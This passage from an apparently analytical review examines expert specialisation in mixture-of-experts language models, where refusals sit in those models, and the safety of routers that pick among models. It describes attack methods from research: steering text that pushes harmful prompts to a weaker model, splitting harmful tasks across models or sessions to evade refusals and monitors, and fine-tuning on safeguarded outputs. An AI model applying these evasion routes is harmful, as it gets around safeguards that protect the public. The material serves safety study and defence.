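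Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation for the committees. A gate that only multiplies by a matrix has to give similar scores to similar hidden vectors, so an expert that is active everywhere may reflect whatever the vectors have in common, such as the syntax of the test questions. They also found that the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used the same experts when the model read a difficult exam question as when it read an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon. The choice of experts moved away from that pattern as the model wrote its answer to the question, so weights recorded at the end of the prompt can miss specialisation that appears only during writing.

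### Evidence of specialisation

Other researchers have found specialists in some of the same models. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons, the individual units that make up each expert. They scored each neuron by the size of its weighted contribution over whole texts and, for each domain, selected the top 6.25% in every layer. In six models, two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

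They then located the neurons selected for only one domain. On average, between 13% and 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of a given domain's exclusive neurons. The gate also routed more traffic to these experts when the text came from that domain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, two of the models with standing committees, their share of the traffic was 26 and 13.5 percentage points higher, respectively, than on other domains. In the model with the weakest effect, the difference was under 4 points.

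The two findings are compatible. A few generalist experts can rank highest in every domain while the use of other experts varies by domain, and a comparison of the top eight would mostly detect the generalists. Zhou and colleagues also found that experts usually serve several domains.

These preferences appear to affect performance. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, found domain-specific experts in ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. In four of the models, they steered the computation towards a chosen domain, which improved results without retraining. Experts specialise much more in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the experts' average weights on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56% of the experts preferred one of the two languages, compared with about a quarter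 in a Nemotron model from Nvidia.

Subjects and languages may be the wrong categories for describing experts. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages where their output was largest. Some matched a subject, such as an expert in OLMoE that is active in patents and legal documents. Many others had much narrower functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing the names of chemicals. The researchers checked 30 of the OLMoE descriptions with new sentences. For instance, one expert should become active at the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. The expert being tested was usually among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the gate left it out 80% of the time.

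Lasy and colleagues, however, conclude that each expert in the same model does many unrelated jobs, though its work is more coherent than a random collection. They looked for the text features that best predict whether the gate will choose a given expert, and grouped the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent job, its 20 best predictors would fall into one cluster. On average they fell into about 11, in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, while 20 random features would have fallen into about 17.

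Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the 20 passages where its output was largest, which could easily miss what the expert does when its output is smaller. Lasy and colleagues studied all the features that help predict which experts are selected, and counted each feature for only one expert, which may have scattered related features over several experts.

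No expert is a dictator in these results, even over a single token. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports that in gpt-oss-20b the highest-weighted of the four selected experts has only 1.1 times the weight of the lowest-weighted. The standing committee is not an oligarchy either, since a large enough vector from another expert can outweigh its members.

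### Where refusals sit

A user's safety depends more on which part of the model makes it refuse harmful requests than on which experts handle chemistry. The gate might send harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing. Refusals might instead arise in the experts that handle the request's topic, or outside the expert layers.

Marbut and colleagues examined three open models and found that the signal leading to a refusal has no single location. Individual experts carry a substantial part of it, spread unevenly over experts and layers, and some of it bypasses the experts. More of it seems to lie outside the experts when the operator's instructions contain safety rules. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that attention, which processes those instructions, produces the refusals that the rules call for, while the experts hold refusals learned in training.

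One way to look for refusal experts is to count which experts run more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Marbut and colleagues found that the few experts this method singles out carried more of the refusal signal than randomly chosen experts in only one of the three models. Some of them may recognise harmful requests without producing the refusal. Research on attacks is consistent with this. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that routing follows a request's topic far more than its harmfulness, and that refusal seems to be located inside the experts that handle the topic.

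*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, changes which experts process harmful requests, even if the examples are harmless, and that this change weakens the model's refusals. The proposed defence adds a penalty to the training loss to keep such requests close to their original routes. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the gate's weights on harmful requests in the original model and in the fine-tuned one.

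### Repairing experts or avoiding them

Keeping the old routes helps only if the experts along them respond safely. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that safety training can improve a model's behaviour without fully correcting its experts. They measured how often OLMoE gave harmless replies to harmful requests disguised in three ways. The original model scored between 0.10 and 0.47. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which adjusts the gate and all the experts together, raised the score to at least 0.99.

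The researchers then made the fine-tuned model process each prompt with the original model's choice of experts. The score fell to between 0.54 and 0.61. Only about a quarter to a half of the improvement remained, depending on the disguise, so the rest had come from the new choice of experts. In effect, the training had worked partly by making the gate select the unsafe experts less.

Their alternative, routing-aware safety alignment, alternates between two steps. The first step identifies the experts that run more often when a disguised request succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version, then freezes the gate and trains only these experts, about 10% to 15% of the total, to refuse. The second step freezes the experts and trains the gate to send disguised requests along the same routes as their plain versions. The resulting model scored 1.00 on all three disguises, and at least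 0.94 with the original routes restored.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method because that method keeps the gate close to its original state, so restoring the old routes changes much less than it does after ordinary fine-tuning. Measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, ordinary fine-tuning moved the routing of disguised requests five to nine times as far as the new method did.

A second experiment tested the choice of experts and included the random control that the committee study lacks. When Liang and colleagues returned the repaired experts to their original state, the harmlessness score fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 0.92. Putting the repaired experts into the original model raised its score from 0.10 to 0.74. These results are convincing evidence of where the new training stored its refusals, but weaker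 evidence of where an ordinary model's refusals are, because the method had trained this particular set of experts to refuse.

In OLMoE, at least 86% of the selected experts were in the first four of the 16 layers, but this doesn't show that the model handles safety there. The average difference in activity between successful and refused requests was about the same size in every layer. The method picks the largest differences within each batch, and the early layers stood out because their routing varied most from one training batch to the next.

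The repair makes the model refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous. After training on all three disguises, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24% of them, up from 5%, though ordinary fine-tuning raised refusals to at least 50%. When attackers could see OLMoE's internals and tried to steer requests away from the repaired experts, they succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. Attackers who adapted their requests over several turns of a conversation still succeeded about half the time, even against a version trained for conversations. Liang and colleagues could not determine whether those requests bypassed the repaired experts or the repair itself failed.

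## Whether a system is only as safe as its weakest reachable component

Attackers who steer a request around OLMoE's repaired experts are trying to reach parts of the model that safety training didn't change. A router gives them a similar opportunity with whole models when one of its models refuses less often than the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, conclude that the security of a routed system ultimately depends on its weakest model. They call this the water bucket effect, after a bucket that holds water only up to its shortest stave. The claim can refer to the average case or the worst case, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or more.

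### Average and worst-case harm

Write wᵢ(x) for the chance that the router picks component i for request x, and hᵢ(x) for that component's harm probability. For one attempt, the system's harm probability is

H(x) = w₁(x) h₁(x) + … + wₙ(x) hₙ(x).

Suppose a strong model has a 0.01 probability of causing harm on a dangerous request, a weak model has a 0.30 probability, and the router picks the weak model 5% of the time. The system's probability of harm is then H = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245. The weak model accounts for 61% of that probability even though it handles only 5% of these requests.

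A user who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. Over m independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − H)ᵐ.

| System | One attempt | Twenty attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0.01 | 18% | 69 |
| Router, 5% to the weak model | 0.0245 | 39% | 28 |
| Weak model alone | 0.30 | 99.9% | 2 |

The 39% figure is based on the router choosing afresh for each attempt. If it always sends the same wording to the same model, and 5% of such requests go to the weak one, the average chance of success over twenty identical attempts is only 22%. Most users would reach only the strong model, while a few would reach the weak one every time and almost certainly succeed. Rewording the request between attempts raises the average back towards 39%.

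The worst case is the highest value of H over all the wordings that serve the user's purpose. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the weakest reachable component sets a ceiling, here 0.30, about twelve times the average figure. The system is exactly as unsafe as that component only under four conditions:

1. Some wording reliably sends the request to the weakest component.
2. That wording leaves the request as dangerous as it was.
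3. No filter outside the components stops the request or the answer.
4. The components work one at a time, so no harmful result draws on several of them.

If steering fails or a filter works, harm stays below the ceiling. If the user can combine several components, the ceiling no longer holds.

The ceiling also applies to each request separately, not to average safety scores. The router described earlier that sent medical and programming requests to the wrong specialists had a harm rate of 2%, although each model's overall rate was 1%. An operator therefore can't determine the ceiling from the models' published scores.

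### Steering a request to the weak model

Zhang and colleagues tested four routers on 250 harmful prompts, many of them disguised to get past refusals. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful replies to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak one, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. Each router predicts whether the strong model would give the better answer, and the researchers set the cut-off so that about half of the prompts went to each model. A random even split should give a harm rate of 43.2%, the average of the two models' rates. The measured rates were between 40.4% and 45.2%, so the routers' predictions gave almost no protection. Users could reach the weak model about half the time without wording their prompts to influence the router.

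The researchers then added text meant to steer the prompts towards the weak model. On one router, the weak model's share rose to 96.2% and the harm rate to 73.4%, almost exactly the 73.5% that the formula gives. On another, one of the three steering methods raised the share to 67%, but the other two lowered it slightly, to about 47%. To explain a similar result on ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra text makes a request look harder, and these routers send hard requests to the strong model. At least one method worked on every router, though two routers never sent more than about two thirds of the prompts to the weak model.

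Commercial routers may be harder to attack because users can't see inside them. The method that worked best on three of the four routers used the router's own scores, which a company need not reveal. A method designed for attackers without such access raised the weak model's share to between 53% and 81%. Those figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the researchers used the same four routers to help develop the method's wording. In a cascade, an attacker doesn't need to steer requests to the small model, because it sees every request first.

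Steering a prompt to the weak model could also make that model less likely to comply. The close match between 73.4% and 73.5% suggests that this did not happen on that router. However, steering worked least well on prompts that hid the request inside long nested fictions, and it almost never redirected them on two routers. Wording that gets past a model's refusals can therefore make a prompt harder to steer.

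A harmful reply also may not work. A model that answers 90% of dangerous requests but gets only 2% of those answers right does no more damage than one that answers 2% and gets 90% right. The model that refuses least may therefore not be the weakest component, because it may be too incompetent to do the most harm.

### Filters outside the components

Suppose a filter reads every answer and stops 90% of the harmful ones, whichever model wrote them. The weak model's harm probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03, and the chance of a harmful answer over twenty attempts at the router falls from 39% to about 5%. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. If it always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, repeated attempts will exploit the gap. Releasing an answer only when several models agree is a stricter filter, and can make harm less likely than it would be with the safest component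 alone.

Zhang and colleagues built a filter that checks prompts for steering text before they reach the router. It caught over 99% of the steered prompts and blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal ones on average. But it only detects steering, so it doesn't stop a dangerous request that the router would send to the weak model anyway. On their prompts, a perfect filter would bring the harm rate back to about 43%, still four times that of the strong model alone.

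Defences can also protect a single model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, examined tests in which an AI agent reads data containing hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases without a defence and in 6.8% with the strongest one. They conclude that the members of a pool should be pairs of a model and a defence. The weakest member may then be an unprotected copy of a good model.

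### Combining models that are each safe

Filters and refusals usually apply to one request at a time, but a harmful task may have several parts. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that many such tasks consist of a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly malicious. A capable model that refuses malicious requests will do the difficult part, and a weak model that seldom refuses can do the easy part, so the task can be completed without either model's safeguards failing.

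In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and Llama 2 70B was rarely capable enough. Neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3% of cases, even when the researchers split the task and gave the same model both parts. Together they succeeded in 43%. If a system were only as safe as its weakest component, the combined rate would have been at most about 3%. GPT-4 judged the code, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Adding Opus to Mistral 7B, a weak model that already succeeded in 24% of cases alone, only doubled the rate.

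Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves with the smallest possible example that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. The example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. If f is forbidden, an agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the pair is not. For instance, if one agent can read patient records but not send anything, and another can send email but not see the records, they can leak a record only by working together.

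The example depends on a joint requirement, meaning that two capabilities together unlock something neither unlocks alone. If every capability unlocked others by itself, a pair could reach only what one member or the other could reach alone. Spera acknowledges that computer security researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools, 42.6% included a step with a joint requirement. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint requirements are common but doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

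The implication does hold in the other direction. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) states that if a combination of skills that agents can load is safe, so is each skill in it. Removing capabilities therefore never makes a safe group unsafe, which supports operators who shrink the reachable set. But this result covers what a group can do, not how likely it is to do it. Removing the strong model from the router in the first example would raise the harm probability from 0.0245 to 0.30.

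Certifying the agents one by one doesn't solve the problem either. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove this with agents that exchange numbers. Agent A₁ sends its partner a 1, and A₂ sends a 2. B₁ runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, and B₂ does so if it receives a 2. All four are harmless alone. A₁ is safe with B₂, and A₂ is safe with B₁, so a certification rule that allows every safe pair must approve all four agents. It then also allows A₁ with B₁, which is unsafe.

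The proof does not rule out a stricter certificate. An inspector could reject B₁ and B₂ because each would run the dangerous program on some message, though this would also ban the safe pairs. Franco and Gershenson reply that two agents can each run a program other than the dangerous one, while the two programs in sequence compute the same thing as the dangerous one. In their construction, however, the first program only encodes the input, and the second decodes it and performs the dangerous computation. The second program counts as harmless only because their definition of danger is limited to exact equivalents of the dangerous program.

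Their point about monitoring carries over better to real systems. When one agent carries out both halves of a task, its monitor has all the evidence and only has to recognise the danger, but when two agents with separate monitors split the task, neither monitor has enough evidence. A monitor with access to everything could treat the whole system as one large agent, but its work grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents that can each be in a thousand situations have a billion joint situations.

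### Split tasks in later experiments

Later work suggests that better refusals do not close this gap. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 multiple-choice questions about biological threats that careful models refuse and weak ones get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The score rose to 50.6% when a weak model split each question into harmless-looking ones, put them to GPT-5 and combined the replies. Guessing explains part of the increase, since the weak model alone scored near chance. Splitting helped little against o3-mini, which already answered 78% of the questions directly, and it lowered accuracy on questions the target model was willing to answer. The gain therefore came from avoiding refusals, so splitting has more room to raise the score when the target model refuses more often.

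Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, studied users who split a harmful request across separate conversations. They define compositional safety risk as the chance that individually acceptable answers become harmful when combined. For each of 600 harmful goals, they asked eight models five neutral questions. The models refused 3% of the questions outright and 7% in part. Larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families tended to give answers more useful for the harmful goal. GPT-5.2 partially refused most often, at 19%, but what it did provide was still comparable in usefulness to other models' answers.

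Liao and colleagues also prove a bound. For k questions, the risk from a model's combined answers differs from the risk already implicit in its training data by at most

√(k × Δ ÷ 2),

where Δ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the answers implicit in the data to the model's own. As the model learns its data better, Δ shrinks and the two risks converge. For answers of realistic length, the bound is too loose to be of use. With five questions it reaches 1, and so permits any risk at all, once Δ is 0.4. A 200-token answer gets there with a divergence of only 0.002 per token. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

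A filter needs a record of earlier questions to catch a harmful task that has been split into parts. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a standard detector that read one question at a time rated a question from a harmful task as more suspicious than a harmless question 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A larger detector improved from 71% to 86% when it judged each user's most suspicious questions together. Users can still dilute the record with harmless questions or open new accounts. Liao and colleagues instead search past conversations for questions that serve the same hidden purpose, even when the topics look unrelated, and give the group to a classifier.

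An operator can remove a weak model from its router, but users can still find weak models elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title says attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Models can also be combined without running together. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless chemistry answers. On dangerous tasks in a neighbouring area, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The open model could then be used without the safeguarded one. Training directly on harmful material was more effective, so the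 safeguards still had some value. For split tasks, the relevant components therefore include every model the user can obtain, not just those behind the router.

### Sending dangerous requests to the most careful model

The weakest-component claim can also overstate risk, because a gate may detect dangerous requests and keep them away from the weak model. Bhatti and Vaddina used the recorded answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests to calculate how much a perfect gate could achieve. The figures for the smaller pools are averages over 200 random selections of models.

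| Models in the pool | Random choice | Best single model | Best choice for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.216 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.166 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.327 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| 44 | 0.336 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

Adding models to the pool can only raise the maximum harm rate, which is set by the weakest member, but it lowers the harm rate under a perfect gate. The last row reaches zero because the gate chooses with hindsight from 44 recorded answers, at least one of which is nearly always harmless, if only by luck. The row for two models is more informative. If their failures were independent, the best choice would leave a harm rate of about 0.11. The measured rate is 0.157, so the models tend to fail on the same requests, and a gate can't help when every component would give a harmful answer.

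Real routers come close to such figures only on kinds of request covered by their training data. On categories of harm missing from that data, the tuned routers that Bhatti and Vaddina tested almost always sent every request to the same model. Caution also has a drawback, since the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Some designs make safety part of the routing decision. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) presents a router that predicts usefulness and security separately for each model, whereas earlier routers used a single quality score. *RADE* (2026) recommends that routers also consider how severe a failure would be, and that systems be able to pass a request to a stronger model even after producing a first answer.

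How much this helps depends on how well the gate recognises danger that the user is hiding. In the first example, suppose the gate sends 99% of openly dangerous requests to the strong model. The probability of harm is then 0.0129 per attempt and 23% over twenty attempts, not far above the 18% for the strong model alone. If a disguise fools the gate half the time, and the models' own harm probabilities stay the same, the probability rises to 0.155 per attempt and 97% over twenty. A disguise that fools the gate may well fool the strong model too, which would raise both probabilities further.

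## Routers that choose among whole models

A router can send dangerous requests to a careful model only if it detects them. Most routers learn instead to predict which model will give the better answer and how much that answer will cost.

### How a router learns

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, described an early method for choosing between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. Their main data were about 65,000 usable votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The average pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes, too few to compare individual models directly, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by their leaderboard scores. They treated a vote between a model from the top two tiers and one from the third tier as a vote between "the strong model"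 and "the weak model". Because a router has to choose before any reply exists, they kept only the prompts and the winners for training. They also bought 120,000 further comparisons judged by GPT-4 for about $700.

From these data they trained a predictor of the chance that the strong model would win on a new request x. One version gives each model a score for the request and turns the difference into a probability:

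P(strong wins | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(s_weak(x) − s_strong(x))).

If the strong model scores 1.2 and the weak one 0.4, the probability is 0.69. The router sends the request to the strong model if the probability is at least a threshold, α. This request goes to the strong model if α is 0.6 and to the weak one if α is 0.8. Cost affects the choice only through α, which the operator raises to save money. Other versions replace the scores with a small text classifier or a fine-tuned language model. Another version needs no training and weights the old votes by how closely their prompts resemble the new one.

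A router that picks at random between a weak model and a strong one has to send half of the requests to the strong model to close half of the quality gap between them. In one test by Ong and colleagues, a trained router did the same by sending the strong model about 37% of the requests. On some benchmarks, their routers cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality.

A threshold suits only the traffic the operator set it for. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, used thresholds that split Chatbot Arena prompts evenly between the models. The same thresholds sent about 98% of requests to the strong model when the requests were school mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

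Routers can make the opposite error with harmful requests, sending too many to the weak model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, who built the RerouteGuard filter, all four routers typically gave the strong model a lower chance of winning on harmful prompts than on mathematics or multiple-choice questions. On one router, the median was 0.10 for harmful prompts, 0.16 for open-ended questions and about 0.25 for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A threshold that split any of the three ordinary sets evenly would have sent more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. The researchers set a separate threshold for harmful prompts, so about half went to each model and the harm rate stayed between 40% and 45%. The harm rate could be higher if the threshold were tuned on everyday traffic.

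The voting data may explain this. A strong model that refuses a request may lose the vote to a weak model that complies, and a router trained on such votes would learn to prefer the weak model for similar requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the router may instead simply classify harmful prompts as easy.

Newer routers predict quality and cost separately for every model. The cost of a reply depends on the history of the conversation, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. Xue and colleagues cite prices for Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, of $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million for text it has already read. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, rereading the text would cost 0.3 cents with the Claude model that has been answering and 1 cent with a rival whose list price is $1.00 per million. A router that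 takes this into account, as theirs does, gives the model that answered first an advantage on every later turn. Its decisions therefore depend on its own earlier choices as well as the user's words.

### What the routers have learned

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the answers of 33 models on 21 datasets and compared ten routing methods on this data. Part of the benchmark uses 20 small models with about seven billion parameters each. The rest uses 13 leading models, including GPT-5, from eight companies.

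On the small models, the four best methods scored almost the same, although one of them trains no neural network and mainly clusters similar requests. All four scored close to a much cruder rule that sends every request in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. Li and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of routing comes from telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and programming. Many routers first use a model to turn the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Replacing the large model used for this step with one of 23 million parameters made no significant difference, which also supports their inference.

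These routers therefore come close to the scheme in which each specialist has authority over one field, and they share its risk of contradictory answers. They do much worse within a field. Two leading routers were correct on 24.6% and 23.2% of the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right. A model picked at random would have been correct on at most 15%.

When choosing among the leading models, the best method was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or equally accurate at 31.7% lower cost. Several other methods did not match GPT-5 at any setting. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chooses from its own list of models, so the result partly reflects that list. The benchmark reports each method's accuracy at its best setting, which was picked using the same results, so the 4% is somewhat inflated.

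Li and colleagues also found that adding models to the pool soon stops helping, even with a perfect router, and that a few well-chosen models can beat a larger random set. Each added model is one more that a harmful request might reach, so after the first few, the operator takes on more safety risk for very little extra quality.

### GPT-5's router

The best-known router came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI, it chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, such as "think hard about this". The router continues to be trained after release on signals that include how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct, none of which measures harm. Users therefore influence the router both through the wording of their requests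 and, collectively, through the data it learns from.

Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of both models take over without any special wording, so they also belong to the reachable set.

The safety gap between the two models extends beyond requests about non-violent crime. The table shows the share of unsafe output on prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Type of prompt | Reasoning model | Fast model | Ratio |
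|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 13 |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 52 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 22 |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 7 |

The ratios in the middle rows are rough, because 0.1% is a rounded figure. If the router split the violence prompts evenly, about 98% of the unsafe replies would come from the fast model. ChatGPT's overall rate of unsafe replies to such prompts therefore depends almost entirely on how many of them the router sends to the fast model. The prompts are deliberately hostile, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

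Which component is least safe depends on the kind of harm, and it is not always the smaller model. On prompts written by biosafety experts who were trying to obtain dangerous information, the reasoning model gave acceptable output 92.1% of the time and its mini version 93.6%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the mini version had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 40% for the full model, but it also answered fewer questions correctly (22% against 55%). A user who runs out of allowance therefore gets a less knowledgeable model that also states fewer falsehoods.

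OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the models into one. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 survey, describes a later version, GPT-5.4, that lets users set how much reasoning effort the model applies. This setting is a gate that the user operates. The survey also notes that OpenAI's public description of GPT-5 covers the routing and safety mechanisms as well as the trained networks, which leaves it unclear what counts as "the model".

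### Routing on safety

Some systems handle requests according to how dangerous they appear. Bhatti and Vaddina report that production software already does this, and cite the vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program. It checks each request for personal data and for attempts to get around refusals, then selects a model from a mixed pool. Operators can set it to block flagged requests or send them to a particular model.

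OpenAI's card describes a related arrangement for biological threats, in which the gate determines how a conversation is checked instead of which model answers it. A first classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second, more thorough monitor looks for dangerous content in them. The first caught 96% of the biology conversations in a test, although about a quarter of those it flagged were about something else. The second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of difficult cases, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the system would miss less dangerous content. When the system detects malicious use through the API, it may hold back that user's output until a monitor clears it.

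Access can also depend on the user. When GPT-5 was released, OpenAI was preparing a programme to give vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the reasoning model. The vetting process then becomes part of the gate, because it helps determine which models each user can reach.

Bhatti and Vaddina's study is the most careful test of whether it helps to choose the answering model by predicted harm. It used 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results. Two AI judges had graded each answer, and the researchers counted it as harmful if either judge did. They divided the seven categories of request, one of which was copyright, into five groups. They then trained a router on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The router was therefore never tested on a category of harm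 it had seen in training.

The router predicts each model's harm probability from the text of the request and picks the model with the lowest. Before picking, it can pull each prediction towards that model's average:

score for model i = λ × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted harm).

The router's choice relies on the individual request when λ = 1. At λ = 0, the request drops out of the formula, so the same model answers every request. The researchers set λ using the training data.

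| Models in the pool | Router | Fixed model chosen on training data | Fixed model chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.230 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.162 | 0.065 |
| 44 | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.000 |

The figures are harm rates, averaged over 200 random pools for the three smaller sizes. The last column is lower than the best-single-model figures given earlier for the same data because here a different model can be chosen in hindsight for each test group. With 44 models to choose from, each test group had at least one model that gave no harmful answers, but no single model avoided harmful answers in all five groups.

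The router reduces harm by 0.007 to 0.031 compared with a fixed model chosen on the training data. On the same requests, it increases harm by 0.036 to 0.082 compared with a fixed model chosen with hindsight.

### Why the baseline decides the verdict

In a hypothetical example, model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about weapons and 30% of requests about fraud, and model B does the reverse. An operator who has seen only weapons requests picks A, and then gets harmful answers to 30% of fraud requests. Someone who already had the fraud results would have picked B, with a rate of 10%. A router that achieved 15% on the fraud requests would halve the operator's harm rate but still be 5 percentage points worse than the choice made in hindsight.

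The comparison with hindsight splits into two parts:

router − hindsight = (router − training choice) + (training choice − hindsight).

With two models, the breakdown is 0.036 = −0.007 + 0.043, and with 44 models it is 0.082 = −0.031 + 0.113. The last term measures how much better an operator could have chosen a single model by knowing the test results, so it doesn't depend on the router. It can never be negative, because the best model on the test results is at least as good there as the one chosen from the training results. In this study, the term grew with the size of the pool and accounts for all of the router's apparent failure.

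No operator can use the hindsight model, so the comparison with the training choice is the one that matters for a decision. The router's win there is less than it seems, because the median difference was zero at every pool size. Tuning set λ to zero in nearly every case. The router sent every request in a test group to the same model in more than 99% of the two-model pools and in all of the larger ones. In 82% to 91% of cases, that was the model the operator would have picked without a router.

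Almost all of the remaining gain came from a different way of picking one model. The router picks the model with the lowest average predicted harm, while the baseline picks the one with the lowest average recorded harm, and using predicted harm occasionally led to a better choice. With all 44 models, the two methods disagreed in only two of the five test groups, and those two groups account for the full 0.031.

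In collective-decision terms, training turned a context-dependent dictatorship into an ordinary one, where the same model always decides. The weakest component is also no longer a concern for such a router, because only one model in the pool can ever answer. An operator could get the same protection more cheaply by installing that model alone.

The results changed when Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the experiment with random splits, so that every category appeared in both the training and test requests. Hindsight then added only 0.003 to 0.030, and the router beat even the hindsight model by 0.015 to 0.036. The router also used several models in at least 59% of the pools.

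The difference comes from what the router can learn. A predictor's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The harm predictor scored 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones. On familiar categories, it can learn which model is more prone to harm on which subject, much as the routers in LLMRouterBench learn which model is good at mathematics. That doesn't help with subjects missing from its training data. A router that decided afresh on every request would have needed an AUROC of about 0.79 with two models, or 0.68 with 44, to beat the training choice. The largest text encoder tested, with eight billion parameters, reached 0.69.

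Both ways of splitting the data match real situations. A company whose users send the same kinds of harmful request year after year is in the favourable case. Bhatti and Vaddina argue that safety routing is meant to handle requests unlike those in its training data, and attackers have good reason to look for such requests.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 393 requests, and leaving it out reduces the added penalty from new categories in two-model pools from 0.041 to 0.011. The advantage of hindsight in the full pool also depends on the judge. It is 0.113 when a harmful verdict from either judge is enough, but 0.012 when only the GPT judge's verdict counts. Of seven safety datasets selected by rules fixed in advance, only three met the researchers' preregistered statistical criterion.

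Li and colleagues also choose their best single model with hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina found that this had not distorted the benchmark. With the full pool of 20 small models, a model chosen from the training data does as well as the one chosen with hindsight, even on entirely new datasets. Choosing with hindsight distorts the comparison only when the best model changes from one kind of request to the next.

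In AgentDojo, the set of agent tests with hidden malicious instructions, even a perfect router that chose the model before the task began would have lowered the harm rate by at most two percentage points. This is largely because the safest model already failed in only 0.2% of cases. A real router would do worse, since it must choose before the malicious text appears. These results show that routing adds little when one model is much safer than the rest. They do not show how much routing could add among agents with different weaknesses, which Bhatti and Vaddina name as the main gap in their evidence.

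### Manipulated routing

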